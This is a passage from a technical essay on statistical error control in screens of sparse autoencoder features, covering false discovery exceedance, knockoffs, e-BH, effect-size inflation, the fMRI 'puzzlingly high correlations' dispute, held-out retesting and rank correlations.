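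One can sometimes estimate the FDP of a particular screen. Sun used the program cashr, which fits the distribution of the correlated noise to the observed statistics and so estimates $L$. Across the liver datasets, the estimates correlated at 0.96 with the true FDP, though they were somewhat too high on average. For a leukaemia dataset in which BH at 10% reported 1,579 of 7,128 genes, cashr estimated the FDP at 54%. The method assumes that the statistics of null features are normal, so its estimates would be doubtful for features that fire on only a few prompts.

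### Bounding the false share of a single screen

False discovery exceedance (FDX) is the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen limit $\gamma$. Controlling it at 5% with $\gamma = 10\%$ means that at least 95% of screens have an FDP of 10% or less. FDR control gives a much weaker bound because it limits only the average FDP. If that average is at most 10%, the FDP can still reach 50% in up to one screen in five.

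Carlson obtains FDX control by augmentation, a method due to Christopher Genovese and Larry Wasserman. The researcher starts with a list that controls the FWER, adds the features with the next-smallest p-values, and stops before the added features exceed the permitted share. Even if every added feature is null, the FDP stays within the limit as long as the original list contained no false hits, which is true with probability 95%. With $R$ hits on the original list, the researcher can add $A$ features as long as

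$$\frac{A}{R + A} \le \gamma .$$

If the original list instead controls the $k$-FWER, it may already contain $k-1$ false hits, and the numerator becomes $k - 1 + A$.

Carlson's experiment with the expert explanation of inflation had 106 hits under resampling with FWER control. If up to 10% of hits may be false, augmentation could add 11 more, for a total of 117. Starting from the 162 hits under 5-FWER control, of which up to four may be false, it could add 13, for a total of 175, since $(4+13)/175$ is 9.7%. The experiment with the news article had three hits under FWER control, and augmentation could add none. It had 17 hits under 5-FWER control, but up to four of those may be false, which already exceeds the 10% limit. The researcher should choose $k$ before seeing which value gives the longest list.

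When the features are copies of one null feature, FDX control at 5% reports the whole set of false hits in at most 5% of screens, compared with 10% under BH. Those screens are still entirely false, but the FDX guarantee explicitly limits how often they occur.

### One finding split over many features

Suppose that one real association is split over 100 identical features and that the other 16,284 features are null and independent. If the association is strong enough, all 100 copies pass. Those 100 hits raise the BH p-value threshold to 0.0006 at a 10% false discovery rate, which lets in about ten null features. These raise the threshold slightly further, and the final list includes about 11 null features. They make up 10% of the 111 hits, as the guarantee allows. But a reader who counts the 100 copies as one finding has 12 findings, of which 11, or 92%, are false.

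If a single feature had represented the association, about 81% of screens that found it would have contained no false hits. The copies cause the difference, because BH counts them as 100 discoveries and allows proportionally more false hits. FDX control does not help here, because augmentation would start with the 100 copies and add 11 more features, all of them null.

To control the FDR over clusters of similar features, the researcher has to form the clusters before testing, without using the outcomes, and then run BH on one p-value per cluster. Grouping the hits afterwards helps describe them but does not restore the guarantee. The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its members is associated with the outcome. The p-value can come from a member chosen in advance, such as the one that fires on the most prompts, or from the average of the members' standardised activations. Using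 the smallest p-value in each cluster without a further correction would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

Geneticists use both approaches. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold* describes thinning the variants to an approximately independent set before applying BH. *Analyzing Genome-Wide Association Studies with an FDR Controlling Modification* counts several detected variants near one causal variant as one true positive and counts false positives by cluster, for methods that tend to report neighbours together. Every pair of variants in a cluster must exceed a minimum correlation. This rule would suit SAE features because it avoids the chains of links that joined nearly all the driving model's features into one cluster.

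Clustering reduces power when one finding is split across several features. In the example, the copies passed together at a correlation of 0.151, while the single cluster needs 0.200. A significant result for a cluster also doesn't show which of its members matters. This is harmless when the members are identical copies, but clustering features that only overlap could hide a real distinction. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a screen meant to list separate findings.

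### Knockoffs

Another way to deal with overlap is to test whether a feature carries information that the other features lack. Model-X knockoffs do this by giving every feature an artificial rival:

1. Generate a knockoff for each feature from the feature matrix alone, without looking at the outcomes. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all $2m$ columns unchanged.
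2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and knockoffs together, and record the importance of each, $|Z_j|$ for the feature and $|\tilde{Z}_j|$ for its knockoff.
3. Compute $W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde{Z}_j|$. For a null feature, positive and negative values are equally likely, because the model has no way to tell the feature from its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

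$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and report every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

The count of strongly negative values estimates how many null features are strongly positive. This version of the last step, called knockoff+, controls the FDR for any sample size and any dependence among the features, if the knockoffs are valid. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method cannot report fewer than 10 features at a 10% target, or fewer than 20 at 5%.

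Shuffled columns don't work as knockoffs, because shuffling destroys a feature's correlation with the other features. A null feature that is correlated with a real one could then easily score higher than its shuffled copy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) notes that permuted copies can lead to extremely poor control of the FDR.

Knockoffs also test a different null hypothesis from a correlation screen. A feature is null for knockoffs if it is independent of the outcome given the values of all the other features. Suppose a model fails on questions about dogs but not on questions about other pets. A "pet" feature will correlate with failure because dogs are pets, so it is a true discovery in a correlation screen. If the SAE also has an accurate "dog" feature, the "pet" feature adds no information about failure and is null for knockoffs. Conversely, a feature can be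 uncorrelated with the outcome but not null for knockoffs. This is true of $B$ if the outcome equals $A - B/2$, where $A$ and $B$ have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5.

Under this definition, each of 100 identical copies of a real feature is null given the other 99, so knockoffs have nothing to find. Near-copies also reduce the method's power. The usual construction for normal data gives each knockoff the same variance as its original and the same covariances with the other features, but makes its covariance with the original lower than that variance by $s$. This $s$ cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which near-copies push towards zero. The knockoffs then almost duplicate their originals, and $W_j$ carries little information. With 16,384 features and 500 prompts, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is exactly zero.

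Generating valid knockoffs requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) sets out the exact construction for a known distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of SAE features. A poor approximation can produce many false discoveries. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) simulated 30 variables from a mixture of three normal distributions. The empirical FDR was 18% with knockoffs from a fitted mixture and 56% with knockoffs from a single normal distribution. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, normal knockoffs can still control the FDR in large samples even when the features are not normally distributed. A researcher would have to show that those conditions hold for the features in question.

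### A knockoff screen of Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Using 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and generated Gaussian knockoffs for them. At an FDR target of 10%, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious.

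The FDR guarantee depends on normal knockoffs, but the features are far from normal. One of the top-ranked features was active on only 5% of the inputs. Its column is mostly zeros, with a few positive values, while a normal knockoff of it takes a different non-zero value on every input, about half of them below the column's mean. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so swapping them changes the joint distribution. A simulation with artificial outcomes on the real features would show whether the resulting error is small or large, but Enkhbayar did not run one. The paper's claim to make no assumption of normality conflicts with this construction.

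Keeping only 512 features was necessary for estimating the covariance matrix, and since the selection ignored the outcomes, it did not favour false discoveries. But it left out more than 98% of the SAE's features and favoured those that are active on most text. Six of the ten top-ranked features were active on more than 60% of the inputs, which suggests that they represent broad properties of a sentence more than specific concepts. Preselection also changes the null hypothesis, which now conditions on 511 other features instead of 32,767. A feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a discarded feature would therefore count as a true discovery.

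The method does not show that the other 75% of features are noise. Knockoffs limit false discoveries but do not measure how many real features they miss. An unselected feature may have a real but weak association, or may duplicate information in another feature. If the knockoffs were valid, the signs of $W_j$ would offer some indirect evidence. Of the 383 unselected features, 203 had positive values, close to the half expected if all were null. Even then, they would be null only given the other features, and many could still correlate with sentiment. Enkhbayar describes the features with strongly negative values as misleading, but they need no special explanation, because under the method half of all null features should have negative values.

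Enkhbayar also cites a ratio of 5.4 between the mean $W_j$ of the selected features and the mean $|W_j|$ of the others. Some separation was inevitable because the method selected features for having large $W_j$. Picking the top quarter of pure normal noise in the same way gives a ratio of about 2. The paper also suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the guarantee is for the average proportion of false positives over repeated screens, and this was a single screen with one random draw of knockoffs.

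### E-values and arbitrary dependence

Wang and Ramdas control the FDR under any dependence by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the money left from a stake of 1 after a series of fair bets against the hypothesis, so a large value is evidence that the hypothesis is false. The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

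$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{qk},$$

and reports the top $k$ features.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If e-BH reports $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $m/(qR)$, so $1/R$ is at most $q\,e_j/m$ for every feature $j$ on the list. Adding this up over the null features on the list gives

$$\text{FDP} \le \sum_{j\ \text{null}} \frac{q\,e_j}{m}.$$

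Each null e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $q\,m_0/m$. The proof needs no assumption about dependence because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related.

e-BH gives up power to handle dependence. Among 16,384 features at a 10% target, a single hit needs an e-value of 163,840, and 100 hits need at least 1,638 each. If a researcher converts p-values into e-values with, for example, $p^{-1/2} - 1$, an e-value of 1,638 requires a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. In the 500-prompt example, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.224, a stricter threshold than Bonferroni's. Wang and Ramdas accept that e-BH on converted p-values will typically be no more powerful than BH. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target in practice, and proposes a way to recover some of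 the lost power.

E-values make more sense when a researcher can construct them directly, especially for data that arrive in sequence. Suppose that removing an irrelevant feature is equally likely to raise or lower the model's score on each new prompt. To test a feature, the researcher starts with 1 and bets half the current total on a decrease each time, multiplying the total by 1.5 after a decrease and by 0.5 after an increase. After 18 decreases in 20 prompts, the e-value is 369. This running total is called an e-process, and it remains valid even if the researcher looks at the results before deciding when to stop. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) develops e-BH for such data.

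In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) built e-processes by running GPT-2 small with and without each feature, which tests whether the model needs the feature rather than whether the two correlate. The model had to complete a sentence with the right name, the same task as in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH selected six of 89 candidate features, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

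Model-X knockoffs with a normal distribution reported none of the 89 features on the same data. This does not show that e-BH is more powerful in general, since the two procedures tested different hypotheses. A simpler reason may also be that knockoff+ has a minimum number of features it can report. If Khera used it at the same 5% target, it could report either no features or at least 20, so it could not have reported only six, however strong the evidence was.

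## What effect sizes add, and why hits must be re-measured

Corrections for multiple testing limit how many hits are null features, but a feature that is not null may still have almost nothing to do with the outcome. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, a feature needs a correlation of 0.207 with 500 prompts but only 0.047 with 10,000, which is about 0.2% of the variance in the outcome. Weak true correlations are probably common, because a feature that overlaps with a relevant one also correlates with the outcome. Suppose a "dog" feature correlates at 0.4 with failure, and a "garden" feature correlates at 0.15 with "dog" but has no other connection to failure. The "garden" feature then has a true correlation of 0.06 with failure, and it passes in about 91% of screens with 10,000 prompts. The p-value doesn't separate such features from important ones, so a researcher also needs to measure the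 strength of each association.

### Measures of effect size

The square of Pearson's correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the outcome's variance that a straight-line prediction from the feature accounts for. For yes/no outcomes, Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the feature's averages on failures and successes, divided by its typical spread within the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_0 - 1)s_0^2}{n_1 + n_0 - 2}.$$

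Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and successes, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the feature's standard deviations in each group. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as large. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher activation than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the feature separates failures from successes perfectly.

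If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, $d$ determines the AUC. A $d$ of 0.74, for example, corresponds to an AUC of 0.70. This relation can fail badly for a feature that is almost always zero. Suppose 100 of 500 prompts are failures, and a feature fires with equal strength on 10 of the failures and on no successes. Its $d$ is 0.74 and its $r^2$ is 0.08, but its AUC is only 0.55, because the other 90 failures tie with every success at zero. The failure rate is 100% when the feature fires and 18% when it doesn't, so the feature is an excellent warning on the few prompts where it fires, though nearly useless as a general detector of failures. One feature in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen had a $d$ of 2.93 but an AUC of 0.84, whereas normal data would give 0.98.

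Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, found similar disagreements when they looked for concepts that predict restaurant ratings. Reviews that mentioned food poisoning averaged 2.32 stars lower than other reviews, and reviews that criticised the service or staff averaged 2.25 stars lower. The $r^2$ was 0.02 for food poisoning and 0.61 for service. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of the texts and changes the average outcome by $g$, then

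$$r^2 = \frac{g^2\,p(1-p)}{s_y^2},$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The two gaps are nearly equal, so the difference in $r^2$ comes almost entirely from how rare food poisoning is. A researcher who ranks features by $r^2$ will therefore favour common, mild problems over rare, severe ones. It seems best to report the gap in the outcome and how often the feature fires, alongside whichever measure the screen used for ranking.

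### Requiring a minimum effect

A volcano plot shows each feature as a point, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and $-\log_{10} p$ on the vertical axis. Features with large effects and small p-values therefore appear in the upper left and right corners. Researchers often draw a cut-off on each axis and keep only the features that pass both.

If the effect size is Pearson's $r$ and every feature has the same number of prompts, the textbook p-value depends only on $r$. All the points then lie on a single curve, and only the stricter of the two cut-offs has any effect. The plot is more useful with a different effect size, such as the gap in failure rate between prompts where the feature fires and prompts where it doesn't. A feature can have a large gap but a high p-value if it fires on only three prompts, or a small gap but a low p-value if it fires on half of them.

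An effect-size cut-off alone does not control errors, and in small samples many null features pass it by chance. With 100 prompts, about 5,300 of 16,384 null features would have a correlation of at least 0.10 in either direction. With 500 prompts, about 414 would, and with 10,000, practically none would.

Requiring both a significant p-value and a minimum observed effect controls how often features with no true effect pass, but not how often features with true effects below the minimum pass. Suppose a researcher with 10,000 prompts requires a Bonferroni-significant p-value and a correlation of at least 0.10. A feature with a true correlation of 0.09 still passes about 16% of the time. If 1,000 features have true correlations of 0.08, about 22 of them will pass.

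To claim that a true correlation exceeds some minimum $\delta$, the researcher has to make "at most $\delta$" the null hypothesis. Fisher's approximation gives a suitable statistic:

$$z_\delta = \big(\operatorname{atanh}|r| - \operatorname{atanh}\delta\big)\sqrt{n-3}.$$

For 16,384 features, the one-sided Bonferroni threshold is $z_\delta = 4.52$. With $\delta = 0.10$, an observed correlation must reach 0.145 with 10,000 prompts and 0.29 with 500. The resulting p-values also work with Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg. Shuffling the outcomes can't supply the threshold, because it simulates a true correlation of zero rather than $\delta$.

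No standard value of $\delta$ exists for SAE features, and there is no obvious reason to adopt conventions from psychology. Researchers can sometimes take a benchmark from another system, such as the randomised networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Testing probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, against these networks removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the effect sizes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), an SAE study of a physics model, likewise calls a feature causal only if its effect is large enough and exceeds that of matched controls. A researcher could run the same screen on a randomised model and require hits to exceed the correlations found there, as long as the comparison allows for noise in both sets of correlations.

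### Why hits look stronger than they are

The estimated effect size of a hit is biased upwards, because a feature is more likely to pass when chance has exaggerated its correlation. Suppose a feature has a true correlation of 0.15. With 500 prompts, its $z$ averages $\mu = 3.37$ and varies around this with a standard deviation of 1. To pass Bonferroni it must reach $c = 4.67$, which is 1.30 standard deviations above its own average. This happens in about 10% of screens. When it does, the average $z$ is

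$$E[z \mid z > c] = \mu + \frac{\varphi(c-\mu)}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)} = 3.37 + \frac{0.171}{0.097} = 5.14,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Converted back, this is a correlation of 0.23. The feature appears to explain 5% of the variance when it really explains about 2%. The same calculation for other true correlations gives:

| True correlation | Screens that detect it | Average correlation when detected |
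|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 10% | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 44% | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 99% | 0.30 |

In the first three rows, the reported correlation depends more on the threshold than on the feature's true correlation. A stricter correction makes the exaggeration worse. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the feature with a true correlation of 0.15 would have an average reported correlation of 0.16 when detected. More prompts reduce the exaggeration. With 2,000, the same feature would pass Bonferroni 98% of the time, and its reported correlation would average 0.15.

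### The dispute over brain-imaging correlations

Brain-imaging researchers argued over this bias in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that some studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, and Vul and colleagues estimated that limit at about 0.74, even if the underlying traits were perfectly related. They asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and learned the methods used in 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, selected the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

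Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, and obtained very high correlations with convincing scatter plots. They recommended either choosing voxels without looking at the behavioural measure, or selecting them on half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other half.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that the whole-brain test is a valid way to find regions with a real association. They accepted that correlations selected after many tests are biased, but estimated the bias at about 0.12 and called it "rather modest". Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also thought the criticism overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound statistical tests.

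In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) agreed that a properly corrected whole-brain test is valid. They rejected the figure of 0.12 because it came from comparing published correlations obtained with biased and unbiased methods, and journals favour significant results of both kinds. They also disputed the defence that researchers had reported the correlations only to describe a significance test. One article had used such a correlation to claim that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variance in a trait, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. In the only reanalysis they knew of, cross-validation reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which lowered the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

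Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than circular analysis. In one of Yarkoni's simulations, researchers choose ten brain regions in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4, and test 20 people at a threshold of 0.005. No correlation below 0.6 can be significant under these conditions. Only 13% of the tests reach significance, and the correlations they find average 0.69. Vul and colleagues replied that small samples and circular selection make each other worse. In a feature screen the two explanations largely overlap, because the number of features makes the threshold so strict.

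Yarkoni also described a second illusion, of selectivity. If a personality trait correlates weakly with activity across half the brain, a small study will find a few isolated regions with very strong correlations. The same could happen in a feature screen. If 1,000 overlapping features each had a true correlation of 0.10 with failure, a Bonferroni screen of 500 prompts would find about seven of them, with measured correlations around 0.22. The researcher might conclude that seven specific concepts are closely associated with failure, when the real association is weak and spread over a thousand features.

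Larger datasets later supported the suspicion that most of the true correlations are small. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used scans of about 50,000 people. In its main sample of 3,928, the median correlation between a brain measure and a behavioural one was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. With samples of 1,000, half of the significant associations were estimated at twice their true size or more.

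They also found that correcting for multiple tests lowers the chance of replication, but this finding depends on their counting a result as replicated only if it passed the same threshold in both samples. Suppose a feature with a true correlation of 0.15 has passed the Bonferroni threshold in one sample of 500 prompts. In a second sample, it has a 10% chance of passing that threshold again, but a 92% chance of passing a single test at 0.05. The looser threshold is appropriate because the second test concerns only that feature.

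Combining measurements from many brain regions in one model may help. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that such models can replicate without thousands of participants. Many researchers still use small samples. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, reviewed 515 studies and found a median of 101 participants. At least one relevant association was significant in 96% of the studies, but only 5% of the studies were registered in advance.

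Researchers who run feature screens can enlarge their samples more easily than brain-imaging researchers can. Marek and colleagues put the cost of scanning at about $1,000 an hour, while running thousands of additional prompts through a model is often cheap unless people have to grade the outcome.

### Intervals and shrinkage

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an effect size, but an ordinary 95% interval is unreliable for a hit. With 500 prompts, the interval for an estimated correlation of 0.23 runs from about 0.15 to 0.31. If the true correlation is 0.15, the interval excludes it in about a quarter of the screens that detect the feature. If the true correlation is 0.10, the interval excludes it in every such screen, because any estimate close enough to 0.10 for the interval to include it would fall short of the threshold.

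Simultaneous intervals solve this by covering all the features at once. For each feature, the researcher computes

$$\operatorname{atanh}(r) \pm \frac{4.67}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and converts the ends back to correlations. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 16,384 intervals misses its true value is at most about 5%, so the guarantee holds for whichever features the researcher picks out. The interval for 0.23 now runs from 0.02 to 0.42. This is disappointingly wide, but it is an accurate account of how little 500 prompts reveal about the strength of a hit. The intervals also provide a minimum-effect test, since any interval that lies entirely above $\delta$ supports the claim that the correlation exceeds $\delta$.

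Shrinkage gives a better single estimate of each correlation by pulling it towards zero. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* explains that this is needed because sampling error makes estimated effects vary more across the brain than the true ones. The paper used 63 studies with 52,979 participants to model how this extra spread decreases as samples grow. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, which covers the same 63 studies, reports that after correction, differences between people had a Cohen's $d$ below 0.2 in most brain areas.

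A simple version for a feature screen assumes that the true values of $\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a feature's true correlation, follow a normal distribution around zero with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate for each feature is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/(n-3)}\,\operatorname{atanh}(r).$$

With 500 prompts, sampling error has a variance of 0.0020. If the observed values have a standard deviation of 0.06, their variance is 0.0036, which leaves 0.0016 for $\tau^2$. The multiplier is 0.44, so an observed correlation of 0.23 becomes about 0.10.

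If the assumed distribution is right, this estimate needs no further adjustment for selection. But if most features are null and a few are strong, assuming a normal distribution shrinks the strong ones too much. Overlap between features also correlates their noise, which can make the observed spread in a particular screen wider or narrower than usual. The researcher would mistake this for a larger or smaller $\tau^2$.

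### Measuring the hits again on new prompts

A second sample avoids these assumptions. If a researcher selects features on one set of prompts and measures them on another, the noise that helped those features get selected is absent from the new estimates. The researcher should report all the retested features, because keeping only those that are significant the second time would again exaggerate the effect sizes somewhat.

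Without new prompts, the researcher can split the existing ones. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 for every estimate. With 1,000 prompts, one option is to select 20 features on one half and test them on the other at $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. This requires a correlation of about 0.135 in the second half. Testing all 16,384 features on the whole sample requires 0.147, so the split appears to make detection easier. But a feature must also reach the top 20 in the first half. If nearly all the features are null and independent, that takes a correlation of about 0.144, and the chance of succeeding twice is lower than the chance of passing once on all the data:

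| True correlation | Test all features on 1,000 prompts | Select 20 on 500, test on the other 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.15 | 54% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 84% |

Selecting 100 features instead of 20 doesn't help, because the power to detect a true correlation of 0.15 is then 33%. A researcher who only wants a list of features associated with the outcome should therefore test every feature on the whole sample, as Carlson does.

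Splitting the data also gives unbiased effect sizes for the selected features, measured on the second half. The researcher can explore the first half freely, trying different layers and pooling rules, removing near-copies and writing descriptions. The correction on the second half only has to count the tests run there. Slow or resource-intensive tests also become practical, because they need to cover only 20 features. The protection disappears if the researcher tries several random splits and reports the one with the best results.

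Prompts that resemble each other must stay in the same half. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts each, and the researcher puts ten from every template in each half. Suppose also that two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 in their outcomes and 0.8 in a null feature's activation. On average, about 87% of the feature's chance correlation with the outcome in the first half will reappear in the second, because both halves contain the same accidental match between templates and failures. A null feature selected with a correlation of 0.25 would therefore show about 0.22 on average when retested. If all the prompts from each template go in the same half, the expected correlation on retesting is zero.

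Resampling can leak information in the same way. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, studied body mass index and brain structure using repeated random samples from 3,401 people. Because a sample could include the same person more than once, they divided the people into five groups before resampling so that no one appeared in both the training and test data. In samples of 25, the voxel with the strongest association averaged an $r^2$ of 0.091, against 0.036 in the full sample, and a voxel with no association reached 0.429 in the most extreme sample. Cross-validation showed that these inflated effects did not carry over to new people. The strongest effect began to generalise at about 100 people and weaker ones at about 400.

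### HypotheSAEs

Movva and colleagues built a method called HypotheSAEs and evaluated it with a split of this kind. It is the source of the headline project that Peng and colleagues use to argue for SAEs as tools of discovery. The method looks for concepts in texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, or which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. It has three steps:

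1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts. The SAEs are small, with 288 features in total for the headlines, 1,024 for the reviews and 4,096 for the speeches.
2. Select features with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty is adjusted until 20 features remain.
3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that distinguishes them. Generate three such labels and keep the one that best predicts which texts activate the feature strongly.

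Movva and colleagues then tested the labels on held-out texts. A language model marked whether each concept was present in each text, and one regression tested all 20 labels at a Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The correction needs to count only these 20 labels, not every feature in the SAE, because the held-out texts played no part in selecting the features. The same headline sometimes appeared in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would not have been enough. Movva and colleagues therefore made sure that no identical headline occurred in both the training and the held-out data. They also kept all excerpts from a congressional speech in the same part of the data and allowed only one excerpt per speech in the held-out set.

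On each of the three datasets, 15 of the 20 labels passed, or 45 of 60 in total. The three competing methods had 24, 23 and 20 pass. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches instead of 20, 33 passed.

The labels that failed may still be related to the outcome. The regression includes all the labels and tests whether each adds information beyond the others, so two labels for nearly the same concept can each make the other insignificant. A label can also pass with almost no association of its own. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant for the speeches, but speeches that fit this label were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican, and its AUC was 0.50. Even a confirmed hypothesis needs to be reported with an effect size, because very small effects can be significant with 12,000 held-out excerpts.

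A label may also fail because it describes its feature badly. Movva and colleagues prove that if the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the gap in the outcome for a label can differ from the gap for its feature by no more than a measure of how poorly the two match. On the restaurant reviews, they generated ten labels for each of 20 features and compared the best-matching label with the worst. The best labels together had an $r^2$ of 0.76 with the ratings, and the worst had 0.61. For one feature, the best label was about disputes over bills or refunds and had an $r^2$ of 0.10, while the worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to complaints and had an $r^2$ of only 0.003.

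## What rank correlations add, and where they fail on sparse features

Pearson's correlation and Cohen's $d$ depend on the sizes of the activations and outcomes, so one extreme value can change them substantially. A rank correlation replaces each value with its place in the order. This suits outcomes such as a judge's ratings, where the step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9.

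### Two rank correlations on six prompts

Suppose a judge rates a model's answers to six prompts out of 10:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Rating | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Rank of activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank of rating | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the two rows of ranks. If no values are tied, it simplifies to a formula in the differences $d_i$ between each prompt's two ranks:

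$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times 35} = 0.66 .$$

Kendall's tau compares prompts in pairs. A pair is concordant if the prompt with the higher activation also has the higher rating, and discordant if it has the lower one. Of the 15 pairs here, 12 are concordant. The three discordant pairs match F with C, D and E, so

$$\tau = \frac{12 - 3}{15} = 0.60 .$$

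Pearson's correlation on the same data is −0.11, because the activation of 60 outweighs the others. If that activation were 6, Pearson's correlation would be 0.62, but rho and tau would not change, since the highest activation has rank 6 however high it is.

Both measures test for a monotone relation, in which the outcome tends to rise (or fall) as the activation rises. They equal 1 if the outcome always rises with the activation, even along a steep curve. They can miss a relation that changes direction, as when a model fails if a feature is either inactive or very active.

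*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) explains that in large samples without ties, rho for a null feature is almost exactly 1.5 times tau. The two tests therefore give nearly the same p-values, and a rho of 0.21 is as strong evidence against the null as a tau of 0.14. Even when the data are normal, as Pearson's test assumes, a Spearman test needs only about 10% more prompts than a Pearson test to detect weak correlations with the same power.

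### The same correction for the same number of tests

Testing 16,384 features with Spearman correlations requires the same multiple-testing correction as testing them with Pearson correlations. If the features are null, independent and untied, the largest Spearman correlation computed over 500 prompts is again typically about 0.18, and the Bonferroni threshold is again 0.207.

*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025), which compares SAE features of galaxy images with 46 known classes of shape, approximates the largest absolute Spearman correlation that a random feature would have with any of $c$ classes over $n$ images as $\sqrt{2\ln(2c)/(n-1)}$. This gives 0.06 for 2,378 images and 0.01 for 76,061. The formula is useful as a quick check, although its values are somewhat too high. For 16,384 tests and 500 samples, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.18.

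The usual p-value for a rank correlation also assumes that observations are independent. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) correlated each SAE feature of a fluid-simulation model with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls, over the time steps of one simulation. The feature chosen for closer study had a rho of 0.85 and a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-31}$, but about 10% of the features had even higher correlations. Consecutive time steps resemble each other, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a simulation will have a strong rank correlation, so this p-value greatly overstates the evidence.

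### The ceiling for features that rarely fire

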